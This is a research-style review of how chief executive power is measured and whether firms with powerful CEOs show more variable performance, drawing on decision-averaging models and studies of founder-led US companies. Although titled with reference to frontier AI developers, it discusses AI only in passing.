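# Chief executive power and corporate risk-taking: the evidence and what it implies for frontier AI developers

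## What chief executive power is and how it is measured

In some companies the chief executive officer (CEO) makes every major decision, while in others several senior people decide by agreement. Researchers in finance and management have asked for decades whether companies whose CEO can decide alone take bigger risks and have more extreme results, both good and bad. The question also matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a bad decision by one of them could hurt people who neither work for the company nor own its shares.

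A CEO runs a company from day to day, heads its other executives and reports to the board of directors. Shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the CEO, set the CEO's pay, approve the largest decisions and can dismiss the CEO. Some directors, called insiders, are also executives of the company. An independent director has no job there and no business or family tie that would make it awkward to vote against management. The chair leads the board and has the most say over its agenda. The board formally controls the CEO, but the CEO often chairs the board. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) followed 336 large US companies from 1992 to 1999 and found that one person held both jobs 86% of the time.

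Adams and colleagues define a powerful CEO as one who can consistently influence key decisions despite potential opposition from other executives. A CEO who gets their way when everyone agrees has not shown power, and one who wins a single argument may have been lucky. A CEO who is powerful in this sense may or may not be bold, competent or selfish. Outsiders almost never see this power being used, since companies do not publish their boardroom arguments, so researchers look for observable facts that should accompany it.

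### Four sources of power

Most measures of chief executive power start from a scheme that the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein published in 1992 and tested on 1,763 top managers at 102 US companies. *Top Management Team Power in China* (Ke, Mao and colleagues, 2019) summarises the scheme as holding that power goes to managers who can cope with uncertainty, either from colleagues and directors inside the company or from markets and institutions outside it. Finkelstein distinguished four sources of power. A CEO who also chairs the board has structural power, which comes from formal position. One who owns a third of the shares has ownership power. A CEO who knows the business and its customers better than colleagues do has expert power, and one whose reputation gives access to banks and ministries has prestige power.

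*Power to the CEO?* (Hammad, 2023) lists the indicators Finkelstein used to measure each source of chief executive power and the variables later researchers used instead.

| Source | Finkelstein's indicators | Common later variables |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Share of the top team with higher titles; cash pay relative to other top managers; number of titles | CEO also chairs the board; CEO's share of top executives' pay |
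| Ownership | Shares of the manager and immediate family; shares of the extended family; being a founder or a founder's relative | CEO is a founder; CEO's stake exceeds some threshold |
| Expert | Experience in the areas most critical to the company; number of fields worked in; number of positions held in the company | Years as CEO |
| Prestige | Seats on other companies' boards; seats on nonprofit boards; stock ratings of those companies; elite education | Outside board seats; a degree from an elite university |

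Of the four kinds of power, prestige gets the least attention from researchers, as Hammad notes, because data are poor and a degree from a famous university is only distantly related to whether a chief executive can win an argument about an acquisition. Structural and ownership power affect such decisions more directly, and company filings document both.

### How the sources become variables

Researchers usually measure chief executive power with yes-or-no variables. Adams and colleagues coded founder status as one if the CEO helped to found the company and zero otherwise. They automatically assigned zero to companies more than about six decades old and to CEOs who had joined four or more years after incorporation, then checked the remaining cases against annual reports and other documents. Founders were CEOs in 9% of their observations. A second variable identified CEOs who were the only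 insider on the board (29%). A third identified CEOs who were both chair and president, or who were chair at a company with no president or chief operating officer who might share in decisions (41%).

These three measures are weakly correlated at most, which suggests that they don't all capture the same thing. The highest correlation between any two was 0.19, where 1 means perfect agreement, and founders were slightly less likely than other CEOs to score on either of the other two measures.

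A worse problem with the only-insider code is that researchers disagree about whether it indicates a stronger or weaker CEO. Adams and colleagues reason that another executive on the board is a potential rival, so a CEO without one is stronger. Agency theory, which treats managers as people whose interests may diverge from the owners', suggests the reverse. On this view, a board full of insiders protects shareholders poorly, so a board with a single insider is more independent and its CEO weaker. One reply is that a lone insider controls what the other directors hear, but two researchers can still look at the same board and record opposite values for CEO power.

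Researchers also measure a CEO's power by the size of their ownership stake, but they disagree on the threshold. Some call a CEO powerful above a 5% stake, others above 20%, and others above the industry median, so a CEO with 10% counts as powerful in some datasets but not others. Ownership can also greatly understate a CEO's share of shareholder votes in companies with dual-class shares (two kinds of share with different numbers of votes). And a large stake also changes the CEO's incentives, since someone whose fortune is in one company may want it run cautiously. If companies with large-stake CEOs take less risk, the explanation could be the CEO's power or the CEO's incentives.

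Another popular measure is the CEO pay slice, the CEO's share of the total pay of the five highest-paid executives. A CEO who earns $10 million while the other four earn $15 million between them has a pay slice of 40%. A high pay slice may mean that the CEO dominates the other executives, or that the CEO is much better at the job. The measure also ignores how the other four divide the remainder. There is some evidence that pay follows power. Van Essen, Otten and Carberry pooled 219 US studies and found that CEOs expected to have power over the pay-setting process receive significantly more in most situations. This supports a link between power and pay on average, but researchers can't infer from high pay alone that a particular CEO is powerful.

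Years in office is another popular measure of CEO power, and probably the most ambiguous. According to *CEO tenure*, a research review, researchers have used it as a proxy for a CEO's skills, for conservatism and rigidity, and for power. This is a problem for studies of risk, because a rigid CEO and a dominant one might behave quite differently.

No single variable fully measures CEO power, so many researchers combine several into an index. Of 131 papers on CEO power from 1995 to 2023, 64 used an index. Of all 131, 90 used the combined CEO-chair role, 75 tenure, 53 share ownership, 40 founder status and 33 the pay slice. Ke and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to weight the parts of an index. If each of Adams and colleagues' three codes counts for one point, a founder with a loyal board and a controlling stake, but with a separate chair and a second executive among the directors,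 scores one. A hired manager with no shares, who chairs the board as its only insider and has no president below, scores two, even though the founder is probably harder to overrule.

Some researchers have tried to measure power more directly. Chinese companies usually list executives in their annual reports by rank, whereas companies elsewhere tend to list them alphabetically, so Ke and colleagues used list position as a measure of how important the company itself considers each executive. They then tested how well rank was predicted by Finkelstein's four sources of power and three others they thought relevant in China (political connections, seniority and gender). All seven together explained 49.5% of the variation in rank, and the structural variables, which measure formal position, explained 44.6% on their own. About half of the variation therefore reflects things that the usual variables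 don't capture. The test excluded the chair and the CEO, who always come at the top of the list, so its results are more informative about executives in general than about CEOs. For *Power Relationships Among Top Managers* (2006), researchers asked the top managers of 51 hospitals who had power over whom. The CEO almost always came out strongest, but in no hospital were all the other managers powerless, and coding CEOs as either dominant or not doesn't capture the power their colleagues hold.

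The choice of measure can reverse a result. *CEO Power and Acquisition Performance*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier results) of 85 studies, compared 11 variables that researchers use to measure CEO power. Companies whose CEOs owned more shares or had served longer did better after buying another company, while those whose CEOs also chaired the board or had elite degrees did worse on some measures of performance.

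### What counts as risk

On the other side of the equation stand the outcomes. The commonest is volatility, how much a company's share price moves, which researchers usually express as the standard deviation of its returns. For the large companies that Adams and colleagues followed, the standard deviation of monthly returns averaged about 9.4 percentage points. Much of that movement has nothing to do with the CEO, because shares rise and fall with the market. Company-specific risk, also called idiosyncratic risk, is the part that the overall market does not explain:

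company-specific return = share's return − (beta × market's return)

A share's beta measures how much it usually moves when the market moves. If a share has a beta of 1.2 and the market rises 2% in a month, the share's expected rise is 2.4%. If the share actually rises 5%, the other 2.6 percentage points are specific to the company. The larger these gaps between actual and expected returns are, in either direction, the higher the share's company-specific risk.

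Other researchers count tail events, which are extreme results such as share-price crashes or returns in the top or bottom 15% of a sample. Still others measure how much a company spends on research, equipment or acquisitions, and how much debt it carries. Spending and debt reflect a company's decisions more directly than its share price does, but they need interpretation. A large research budget is risky only if its payoff is uncertain. Debt makes shares more volatile even if the underlying business hasn't changed, so studies of volatility generally control for it, along with company size, age and industry.

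In this report, performance variability means how widely results scatter around what one would expect, upwards as well as downwards. High variability is different from poor performance. Suppose ten companies run by consensus each return between 4% and 6% in a year, for an average of 5%. Of ten others run by dominant CEOs, five gain 25% and five lose 15%, so their average is also 5%. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that CEO power makes no difference, and would miss that the second group had the largest gains and all the losses. Adams and colleagues reported a similar pattern, in which companies with more powerful CEOs had more variable results but no worse average performance.

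Results can also vary between companies or within one company over time. Some powerful CEOs might be reliably excellent and others reliably poor, or a single company might swing between very good and very bad years under the same CEO. Only swings within a company suggest that one person's power leads to both good and bad decisions there, so it helps to test for the two patterns separately.

### Which way the cause runs

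A strong correlation between CEO power and variability in company performance may not mean that power causes the variability. For example, after a terrible year, a company's directors might also appoint the CEO as chair to speed up decisions. At another company, the CEO might use the credit for a superb year to become chair too. A researcher would then find powerful CEOs at both the worst and the best performers, although power produced neither result.

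Power and risk may go together because risk changes power, or because a third factor drives both. Economists call this problem endogeneity. A company's age could be such a factor, since young companies are more volatile and more likely to have a founder in charge. That would make power look riskier than it is. The bias can also make power look safer than it is. If owners put tighter limits on the CEO when a business is unpredictable, the riskiest companies will have the weakest CEOs.

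Researchers can partly address this problem by checking whether the change in power came before or after the extreme results. They can also look for something that alters who holds power but has no other plausible link to risk, such as a founder's death. Han, Nanda and Silveri (2016), in *CEO Power and Firm Performance under Pressure*, argue for studying crises that start outside the company, because past performance can affect how much power a CEO has, and because a CEO whose own mistakes caused a crisis may well handle it badly too. Some studies use none of these methods, and their findings deserve less weight.

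### A large literature with mixed results

Ozgen, Mooney and Zhou (2025), in *CEO Power*, reviewed 580 articles and found unclear concepts and inconsistent measures and methods. They also found that researchers pay too little attention to differences between countries and to how changes in corporate governance have affected CEO power. Those changes matter when applying old results today, because a combined CEO-chair role may not confer the same power under a modern, mostly independent board as it did in 1995.

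The findings disagree, as one would expect with so many definitions in use. Some studies link long tenure to better company performance and others to worse, and the same is true of combining the CEO and chair roles. Most published papers report that companies with powerful CEOs take more risk, but a minority report that they take less. Some find a nonlinear relationship. Chintrakarn and colleagues (2015), for example, found that risk-taking rose only among CEOs in the top quarter by pay slice. Zou and colleagues (2021) found more risk where the CEO was a founder or owned more shares, and less where the CEO had served longer. They found no statistically significant relationship between risk and whether the CEO also chaired the board, which is the most popular measure of CEO power.

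## Why concentrated decisions should produce more extreme results

Even able executives who want the best for their company make mistakes. When several of them decide together, their mistakes partly offset one another, but nothing offsets the mistakes of a CEO who decides alone. Adams and colleagues therefore predict that companies with more powerful CEOs will have more variable performance.

They took the idea from economists who study human error. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, uses an investing analogy. If someone divides a fortune equally among ten managers who work independently, one brilliant or hopeless manager changes the total only a little. If a single manager from the same pool gets all the money, the expected return is the same but the actual return is much less predictable. Sah applied this to governments and conjectured that dictatorships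 have more volatile economies than democracies, with Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore among the successes and Idi Amin's Uganda among the disasters.

### Averaging out errors

Suppose five executives each estimate what another company is worth, and their own company bids the average. Nobody is biased, but each person's error has a standard deviation of $10 million. If the errors are independent, the error in the bid has a standard deviation of only $4.5 million, because some people guess too high while others guess too low. The general formula, for people who are equally accurate, is:

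variance of the group's error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × S]

σ is the standard deviation of each person's error, ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, and S is the sum of the squared weights that the group gives its members. If all n members have equal weight, S is 1/n. If the CEO has 60% of the weight and each of four other members has 10%, S is 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

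| Who decides | S | Standard deviation, independent errors | Standard deviation, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five people with equal weight | 0.2 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| CEO with 60%, four others with 10% each | 0.4 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| CEO alone | 1 | 10 | 10 |

When errors are independent, even a dominant CEO can reduce the spread by more than a third by giving colleagues 40% of the weight. The reduction is much smaller when errors are correlated, and so is the difference between a dominant CEO and a group of equals.

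Adams and Ferreira (2010), in *Moderation in Groups*, tested the averaging idea on an Alaskan lottery in which people bet on when the ice on the Tanana River will break up. The standard deviation was 6.84 days for the 215,713 guesses by individuals and 5.94 days for the 74,332 guesses by betting pools. If members' preferred dates had been independent, averaging would have reduced the spread to 4.8 days even in pools of two. Pool members probably think alike to some extent, since the brochures that come with the tickets list past break-up dates. Compromise may not explain all of the difference between individuals and pools, because people who bet both ways were more likely to make their extreme guesses alone. An executive whose colleagues dislike an extreme idea usually can't pursue it alone with the company's money, but a sufficiently powerful CEO can.

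### Accepting and rejecting projects

Some decisions can't be averaged, since a company either builds a factory or doesn't. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz modelled yes-or-no choices in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In their model, two managers evaluate proposed projects, and neither can reliably tell the good ones from the bad. In what they call a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if both managers approve it, while in a polyarchy either manager's approval is enough.

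Suppose two managers would each accept 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that their errors are independent. If both must approve a project, the company accepts 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good projects and 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of bad ones. If either can approve a project alone, the company misses a good one only when both managers reject it, which happens 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time, so it accepts 96% of good projects. By the same reasoning, it accepts 51% of bad ones.

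The table also shows how this affects results, assuming half of all proposals are good, a good project earns 10, a bad one loses 10, and a rejected one earns nothing.

| Rule | Good projects accepted | Bad projects accepted | Average result per proposal | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 64% | 9% | 2.75 | 5.4 |
| One manager decides alone | 80% | 30% | 2.50 | 7.0 |
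| Either can approve | 96% | 51% | 2.25 | 8.3 |

Results become more variable as the rule loosens. The average falls slightly here, but whether it falls depends on the payoffs. If good projects earned 30 instead of 10, the three averages would be 9.15, 10.5 and 11.85, and the loosest rule would have the highest average. So the theory doesn't predict in general whether companies with powerful CEOs do better or worse on average.

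Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the model to a committee of n people that accepts a project if at least k of them approve. If each member approves a project with probability p, the chance that the committee accepts it is:

P(accept) = sum, from j = k to n, of C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j people out of n. If each member accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, as before, a committee of five that decides by majority accepts 94% of good projects and 16% of bad ones, which is better on both counts than one person alone. If all five must agree, the committee accepts only 0.2% of bad projects, but also only 33% of good ones. How cautious a group is therefore depends on how many members have to say yes.

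The usual measures of CEO power, such as whether the CEO chairs the board, don't distinguish between two kinds of power that should have opposite effects on risk. A CEO who can approve projects without anyone's agreement, while other executives can still get theirs approved too, gives each project an extra chance of acceptance, which should make results more variable. A CEO who can only veto adds an extra hurdle, which should make results less variable. Both are power in the sense of getting decisions through despite opposition. A CEO who alone decides everything has both kinds, and accepts 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones. Such a company is riskier than one where two people must agree, but safer than one where any division head can go ahead.

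The example assumes that rejection is safe, but a company whose main product is becoming obsolete may take a bigger risk by vetoing the replacement than by approving it. The example also assumes that managers apply the same standard under every rule. Sah points out that managers who know nobody will check their decision should be pickier, which would narrow the gap between the rules.

Sah also argues that strict approval rules particularly hinder innovation. Experts struggle to judge unfamiliar ideas and to explain them to each other, so each may reject even a very good one. If the technical, marketing and finance departments each have a veto and each would approve a particular good idea 30% of the time, the idea would pass 2.7% of the time, compared with 30% if one person with the same doubts decided alone. When photocopying became feasible, almost all the major office equipment companies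 failed to see an attractive market for it, and Xerox was the exception. Powerful CEOs may therefore matter most for the unusual projects that could make or ruin a company.

### Why the effect should depend on the industry

Even a dominant CEO can have little effect on results if the company has few real choices. Managerial discretion is the freedom executives have, within their industry and company, to choose between courses of action. Some organisation theorists, such as Hannan and Freeman, have argued that outside constraints and internal inertia leave managers little influence over how their companies perform. Hambrick and Finkelstein replied in 1987 that executives' values and experience affect results when discretion is high but not when it is low.

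Adams and colleagues combine this with the psychological concept of a "weak situation", in which people's choices vary widely and are hard to predict because the circumstances don't point to an obvious answer. Strategic decisions are often made in such situations. Two competent people can look at the same market and disagree about whether to enter it, so the decision depends heavily on whose opinion prevails.

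Suppose that markets, weather and luck give every company's results a standard deviation of 20, and that top executives' errors add to this. At a software company, the errors affect results in full. If the CEO decides alone and the CEO's errors have a standard deviation of 10, the total is √(20² + 10²) = 22.4. If five equally powerful executives average their judgments, and their errors are just as large but independent, the total is 20.5. At a water company whose regulator sets its prices, perhaps only a tenth of each error reaches the results. The totals are then 20.02 and 20.005, a difference too small for any study to detect. So if the theory is right, the link between CEO power and performance variability should be clearest in industries where executives have the most discretion, and a study that mixes all industries may understate it.

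### Honest and able CEOs

In the examples so far, the CEO is as accurate as everyone else and wants the same things, so the extreme results don't depend on selfishness or incompetence. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2001) illustrate this with AT&T in *Fallible Executives, Centralization of Decision-Making and Corporate Performance*, an early version of their study. C. Michael Armstrong, who had a reputation as one of the best managers in the US, spent 1997 to 1999 buying companies so that AT&T could sell every telecommunications service itself. Investors liked the plan at first, but by the summer of 2000 it was clearly failing, and AT&T later restructured. The company's president, John Zeglis, had disagreed with the acquisition strategy. Requiring both men to agree might have stopped it, but it's easy to find a dissenter who was right in hindsight, and the same rule would also block some strategies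 that succeed.

Decisions could vary less if a good enough CEO made them alone. In the example of five executives with independent errors, this happens if the CEO's errors have a standard deviation below about 4.1 and everyone else's remains 10. Boards presumably choose a CEO more carefully when more depends on the choice. This is an old argument for concentrating authority. Sah doubts that it is very strong, because candidates learn how to do well in any selection process and nobody can fully foresee which abilities an organisation will need. Having several decision-makers with different abilities partly protects against choosing the wrong kind of person.

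### Groups that go to extremes

Groups often don't settle in the middle of their members' opinions, although the averaging argument assumes they do. In 1961 James Stoner found that people chose riskier options after discussing them in a group, which psychologists called the risky shift. Later experiments showed that groups can also become more cautious. *Frame-Induced Group Polarization in Small Discussion Networks* (Gabbay, Kelly and colleagues, 2018) describes the general pattern, group polarization, as a shift towards a more extreme decision when members already lean the same way. The term doesn't mean that the group splits into opposing camps. According to Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, hundreds of studies in more than a dozen countries have found group polarization.

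Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarization, and *Group Polarization in Board Decisions about Strategic Change* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes how both could work in a boardroom. A director who disagrees with the majority may keep quiet for fear of looking difficult and losing the seat. The directors also hear mostly arguments for the view most of them already hold, and become more confident in it. Groupthink is a related problem in which members want unanimity so badly that they stop thinking critically.

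There is some evidence that real boards polarize. Zhu (2013), in *Group polarization on corporate boards*, studied acquisition premiums, the amounts that buyers pay above a target's market price. Boards whose directors had experience of relatively high premiums tended to support even higher ones, and boards used to low premiums tended to support even lower ones. The effect was stronger where the board had more influence. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in how far 2,537 Chinese listed companies changed strategy when performance fell. But both studies infer directors' views before the discussion from what had happened at companies where they served earlier. A company that already plans a drastic change might recruit directors who have been through one, which would produce similar data even without polarization.

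Suppose polarization during discussion multiplies a group's average error by some factor. With five equal members and independent errors, that factor would have to exceed 2.2 to cancel the benefit of averaging and spread the group's errors more widely than those of a CEO alone. With errors correlated at 0.5, a factor of 1.3 would be enough. Polarization is therefore a much more serious objection for groups whose members think alike, and these groups also polarize most.

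Groups can go to extremes for good reasons too. Sobel (2006), in *Information Aggregation and Group Decisions*, shows that rational people who pool their information may choose something more extreme than any of them would have chosen alone. Suppose five executives start with even odds that a new product will succeed, and each then finds independent evidence that would justify 70% confidence. Together they should be about 99% confident, so the group may reasonably risk much more of the company's money than any of them would have alone. Roux and Sobel (2015), in *Group Polarization in a Model of Information Aggregation*, give conditions under which a group's decisions vary more than an individual's for this reason. The group's bets are then larger but also better informed. This is a stronger objection to the claim that groups always act moderately than to the claim that they make smaller mistakes.

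### Colleagues who share the CEO's errors

The calculation for the five executives works only if their evidence is independent. If all five read the same consultant's report, they have one piece of evidence between them and should still be 70% confident. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007) argue that people don't adjust enough for shared sources, so the executives may become nearly certain after reading one report.

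Shared errors also limit how much a larger group can reduce variation. When errors correlate at 0.5, averaging the judgments of five executives reduces variation only as much as averaging about 1.7 independent ones, and no committee, however large, can bring the standard deviation below 7.1. A ten-member board may therefore have far fewer than ten independent opinions.

A powerful CEO can make this worse by choosing the other executives. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, compare organisations in which one boss appoints everyone, including the next boss, with those in which each manager appoints only their own successor. Good managers are better than bad ones at spotting good successors, but both make mistakes. Suppose good managers choose a good successor 80% of the time and bad managers 40% of the time. In the long run,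 two-thirds of managers are good under either system. With separate appointments, both managers in a pair are good 44% of the time and both are bad 11% of the time. When one boss appoints both, these figures rise to 48% and 15%, because a bad boss is likely to make two bad appointments. The average quality is the same, but all-good and all-bad teams are both more common.

This objection therefore applies less to the theory than to how researchers test it. A company may have a separate chair, a president and several inside directors, all of whom owe their jobs to the CEO and see the business as the CEO does. Its decisions would be nearly as variable as those of a CEO who decides alone, but by most measures the CEO would count as weak.

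### Secure managers who avoid risk

Agency theory predicts the opposite. Shareholders can spread their money over many companies, but a CEO's job, reputation and often much of their wealth depend on one. If a bold project fails, the CEO may lose all three, while most of the gains from success go to shareholders. A CEO who is free to choose may therefore avoid such projects, or buy unrelated businesses to steady the company's profits. On this view, pressure from shareholders makes managers take risks, and power protects managers from that pressure.

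Gong, Guo and colleagues (2025) make a similar prediction in *CEO Power and Dispersion of Acquirer Returns*, using Sah and Stiglitz's framework. In their model, an acquisition must pass a powerful CEO's test as well as the board's. The board would accept any deal with a positive expected value. The CEO, who could lose the job over a visible failure, subtracts a penalty for uncertainty (the "safety wedge") from that value and rejects deals that no longer look worthwhile. The penalty grows with the CEO's power, so powerful CEOs reject more of the deals that could turn out extremely well or extremely badly.

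Powerful CEOs are the hardest to dismiss, so the model makes more sense if power gives them more room to act on their fear of dismissal without making them more afraid. A weak CEO may dread a risky acquisition just as much but be unable to stop a board that wants it. Power could also reduce the fear by making dismissal less likely, and we can't tell from the theory alone which effect is larger.

The two predictions are partly compatible, because agency theory is about how much risk CEOs want and the averaging argument is about how much their judgements differ. Powerful CEOs might be more cautious on average and still differ more from each other, if many are timid and a few are reckless. A CEO might also veto risky acquisitions but spend heavily on a research project that every colleague doubts. Power would then appear to reduce risk in a study of acquisitions, but might appear to increase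 it in a study of the company's share price.

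## Evidence that firms with powerful chief executives have more variable results

If colleagues' objections offset some of a CEO's mistakes, companies where nobody can overrule the CEO should have more big successes and more big failures. Adams and colleagues tested this on large US companies in the 1990s and found the predicted pattern, most clearly where the CEO was a founder. Later researchers have found similar patterns in other companies and periods, though it is less clear that power itself is the cause.

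### Large US companies in the 1990s

Adams and colleagues studied 336 companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, excluding financial companies and utilities. They added up their three yes-or-no codes to give each company a power score. They first compared the top fifth of companies by score with the bottom fifth, 69 in each group. For each company, they averaged the company-specific return over the months from 1992 to 1999. These averages had a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points in the high-power group and 0.7 in the low-power group. Both the best and the worst performers had powerful CEOs.

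This comparison proves little on its own. The high-power companies may have been younger or in more volatile industries, and luck can produce a spread of this size. If a share's monthly returns have a standard deviation of 9.4 points, its average monthly return over 96 months has a standard deviation of 9.4 / √96, or about 1 point, even if every company is equally well run.

The main test allows for such differences between companies, and it has two steps. Adams and colleagues first measured the gap between each share's actual and expected return every month, ignoring whether it was a gain or a loss. They then fitted an equation to explain the size of the gap:

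size of gap = a + b₁ × founder + b₂ × only insider + b₃ × combined titles + effects of other characteristics

Here b₁ is how much more a founder-led company's results differ from expectations, in either direction, than those of a similar company with another kind of CEO. The other characteristics include the company's size, age, debt, industry and number of business lines, and the CEO's tenure and shareholding.

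The average gap was 6.5 percentage points a month. It was 1.2 points larger under a founder-CEO, an increase of 18.5%, and 0.3 points larger where the CEO was the only insider on the board, an increase of 4.6%. The 4.6% increase is about the same as the expected difference between two companies 22 years apart in age. The gap also grew with the CEO's shareholding up to a stake of about 21%, and shrank beyond that. This fits the idea that CEOs become more careful when most of their own wealth is at risk.

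Those results combine differences between companies with changes within each company over time. To isolate the changes over time, Adams and colleagues also calculated how much each company's share returns and return on assets (profit divided by total assets) varied over the eight years, and tested whether the variation was larger at companies with more powerful CEOs.

| Measure of CEO power | Unexplained monthly returns | Volatility of returns over time | Variability of return on assets over time |
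|---|---|---|---|
| CEO is a founder | 18.5% larger | about 22% higher | about 40% higher |
| CEO is the only insider | 4.6% larger | no clear difference | about 32% higher |
| CEO combines the top titles | no clear difference | no clear difference | about 27% higher |

The profit results matter because they don't depend on investors' moods, but they are statistically weaker, each significant only at the lenient 10% level. The founder results are the most consistent.

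The 22% figure comes from comparing fluctuations at founder-led companies with those at other companies, not from tracking the same companies before and after a founder left. Any lasting difference between the two groups that the controls miss could therefore also explain it.

Average performance was mostly no worse under powerful CEOs. Founder-led companies had a return on assets 1.7 percentage points higher than others, and a higher Tobin's Q, which is the ratio of a company's market value to its book value. Companies whose CEO was the only insider had a return on assets 1.2 points lower than others, but a slightly higher Tobin's Q. Combined titles made no difference to either measure.

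Adams and colleagues' sample probably makes founders look better than it should. They picked companies from the 1998 list and looked back to 1992, so a company that collapsed in between is missing, and a young company could reach the list only by growing very fast. They argue that the missing failures make their main result harder to find, since volatile companies are the most likely to fail. That is a reasonable defence of the result on variability, but the comparison of averages is still biased.

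### Where the effect appears

If a CEO's judgement matters only where there are real choices to make, power should have little effect in industries that leave executives little discretion. Adams and colleagues tested this with ratings by Hambrick and Abrahamson, who asked academic experts how much freedom managers had in 17 industries and used the answers to estimate ratings for 53 more. Oil and coal products rated low and industrial machinery rated high. Adams and colleagues then compared the top 40% of industries with the bottom 40%, leaving out the middle, where the ratings were least reliable.

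All three measures of power had a detectable effect on share returns in the high-discretion industries, but none did in the low-discretion industries. The estimated effect of a founder-CEO on the monthly gap was 1.8 percentage points greater in high-discretion industries than in low-discretion ones, and the effect of the CEO being the only insider was 1.3 points greater. Combined titles were also associated with larger swings in high-discretion industries, although they made no clear difference in the sample as a whole.

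This is probably the study's best evidence that CEOs' decisions contribute to the variability. The experts might have rated an industry as high-discretion partly because its companies were volatile, but that would explain only why such industries fluctuate more, not why CEO power matters more in them. One finding fits less well. In low-discretion industries, companies whose CEO was the only insider had *less* variable profits and valuations than others. Adams and colleagues suggest that past volatility may make boards less willing to leave the CEO as the only insider.

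They also tried a fourth measure of power, whether the CEO helps to choose new directors. They counted a CEO as involved if the board had no nominating committee or if the CEO sat on it, which was true 40% of the time. This measure had no relationship with variability, although many researchers expect directors to go easy on a CEO who picked them. It may be a poor measure, because nominating committees often consult the CEO even when the CEO isn't a member. Alternatively, boards may leave most decisions to management, in which case a CEO's power over other executives matters more than power over the directors. The second explanation would fit the averaging argument, since an outside director who hears about a plan once a quarter can't moderate it as much as an executive who helps to write it.

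### Did power cause the swings?

Extreme results could also change who has power, so Adams and colleagues checked which came first. Extreme returns, defined as those in the top or bottom 15% of the sample, were more likely after a CEO became the only insider on the board. CEOs were no more likely to become the only insider after extreme returns, and may have been slightly less likely.

That counts against the simplest version of the alternative, but only for one measure. Only-insider status changed in 16% of company-years, combined titles in 7% and founder status in 1%, so the test provides almost no evidence about founders, for whom the results were strongest. Even when a change in status comes before extreme results, it may not have caused them. An executive may leave the board because of a fight over a risky plan that the company has already adopted, and the plan would produce the extreme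 results whoever was on the board.

To study founder CEOs, Adams and colleagues used two instruments, the economists' term for facts that affect who holds power but have no other link to risk. One was the share of a company's founders who had died before 1992, since those founders could no longer be CEO. The other was the number of founders, since a company with more founders is more likely to still have one in charge. The test uses only the part of founder status that these two facts predict, which excludes the effect of a company's results on whether a founder stayed or left.

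The estimated effect of a founder-CEO survived this test and grew from 2.1 percentage points of monthly volatility to 8.9. Adams and colleagues conclude that reverse causation had been hiding part of the effect. A companion paper, *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005), provides some independent support for this, finding that founders are more likely to step down after either very good or very bad results. If volatile companies tend to lose their founders, a simple comparison will understate how much founders increase volatility.

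But 8.9 points is suspiciously large. Average monthly volatility in the sample was 9.4 points, so this estimate implies that putting a founder in charge roughly doubles it. More likely, the instruments also reflect other differences between companies. Companies whose founders have all died are old, and old companies are steadier for many reasons. Adams and colleagues control for age, but they assume that each extra year has the same effect, and the difference between a company's tenth and twentieth years is surely greater than that between its ninetieth and hundredth. The number of founders may also vary with the type of business.

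Even a perfect instrument would measure the effect of having a founder as CEO, not the effect of power. A founder usually knows the business better than any successor, owns more of it, and may be more optimistic about it. The evidence is also limited because it comes from few founders. In the companion paper, which used almost the same sample, only 50 of the 321 companies had a founder as CEO at any time in the period. These tests make it fairly unlikely that extreme results simply lead to powerful CEOs, but they leave open whether founders' companies have more variable results because founders are hard to overrule or because they want different things.

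### Founders and their successors

A much larger study, *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach 2009), can compare the same company under two CEOs. It covers 2,327 large listed US companies from 1992 to 2002, of which founders ran 361 at some point. Share-price volatility averaged 49.8% for the founder-led companies and 38.4% for the others. This comparison doesn't adjust for age or size. The founder-led companies were typically smaller and about 20 years old, compared with 42 for the rest, so we would expect them to be more volatile under any CEO.

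Comparing founders with their successors at the same company is more informative, because it rules out the explanation that founder-led companies are just a different kind of company. The sample included 123 cases in which a founder handed over to a non-founder. Using this comparison, Fahlenbrach estimates that founders spent more on research and development, relative to assets, by about 22% of the sample average. For buildings and equipment the difference was 38% of the average, although this estimate is much less certain. Timing could still explain these differences, because a founder may hand over when the period of rapid growth is ending, and spending would then fall whoever took over.

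Fahlenbrach also used instruments, including whether the company carried a founder's name when it went public. As in the previous study, the estimates became implausibly large. They imply that a founder raises yearly capital spending by 15.5% of the company's assets, when the average company spends 6.2% in total. Two studies with overlapping instruments both produced such large estimates, which is a reason to trust the direction of the effect more than its size.

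The acquisitions look less like reckless gambling. Founder-CEOs bought more companies per year than other CEOs, but the total value of their purchases relative to company size was no different, so the typical deal was smaller. More of their acquisitions were in their own industry (61%, compared with 53% for other CEOs), and investors did not react badly to the announcements. An overbearing founder trying to build an empire would presumably have bought bigger companies in less familiar businesses.

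Founders' companies were also good investments. Someone who bought equal amounts of shares in all of them each July from 1993 would have earned 8.3% a year more than a standard benchmark predicts. After Fahlenbrach controlled for many other characteristics, the advantage was 4.4% a year. It was smaller but still present when he removed technology companies, and it appeared in both halves of the period.

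These returns are puzzling because anyone can look up whether a CEO founded the company. If founders were reliably better, investors should have bid up the shares until the extra return disappeared. Fahlenbrach suggests that founders may have pursued aggressive growth at a time when growth happened to pay, and that the same strategies might do damage in other periods. His data come mostly from a long economic expansion. He cites an earlier study of 47 founder-led companies from 1980 to 1991 that found no overall effect on share returns. In the 1980s, Johnson and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise when a founder died suddenly, possibly because the death broke up a large block of shares and made a takeover easier.

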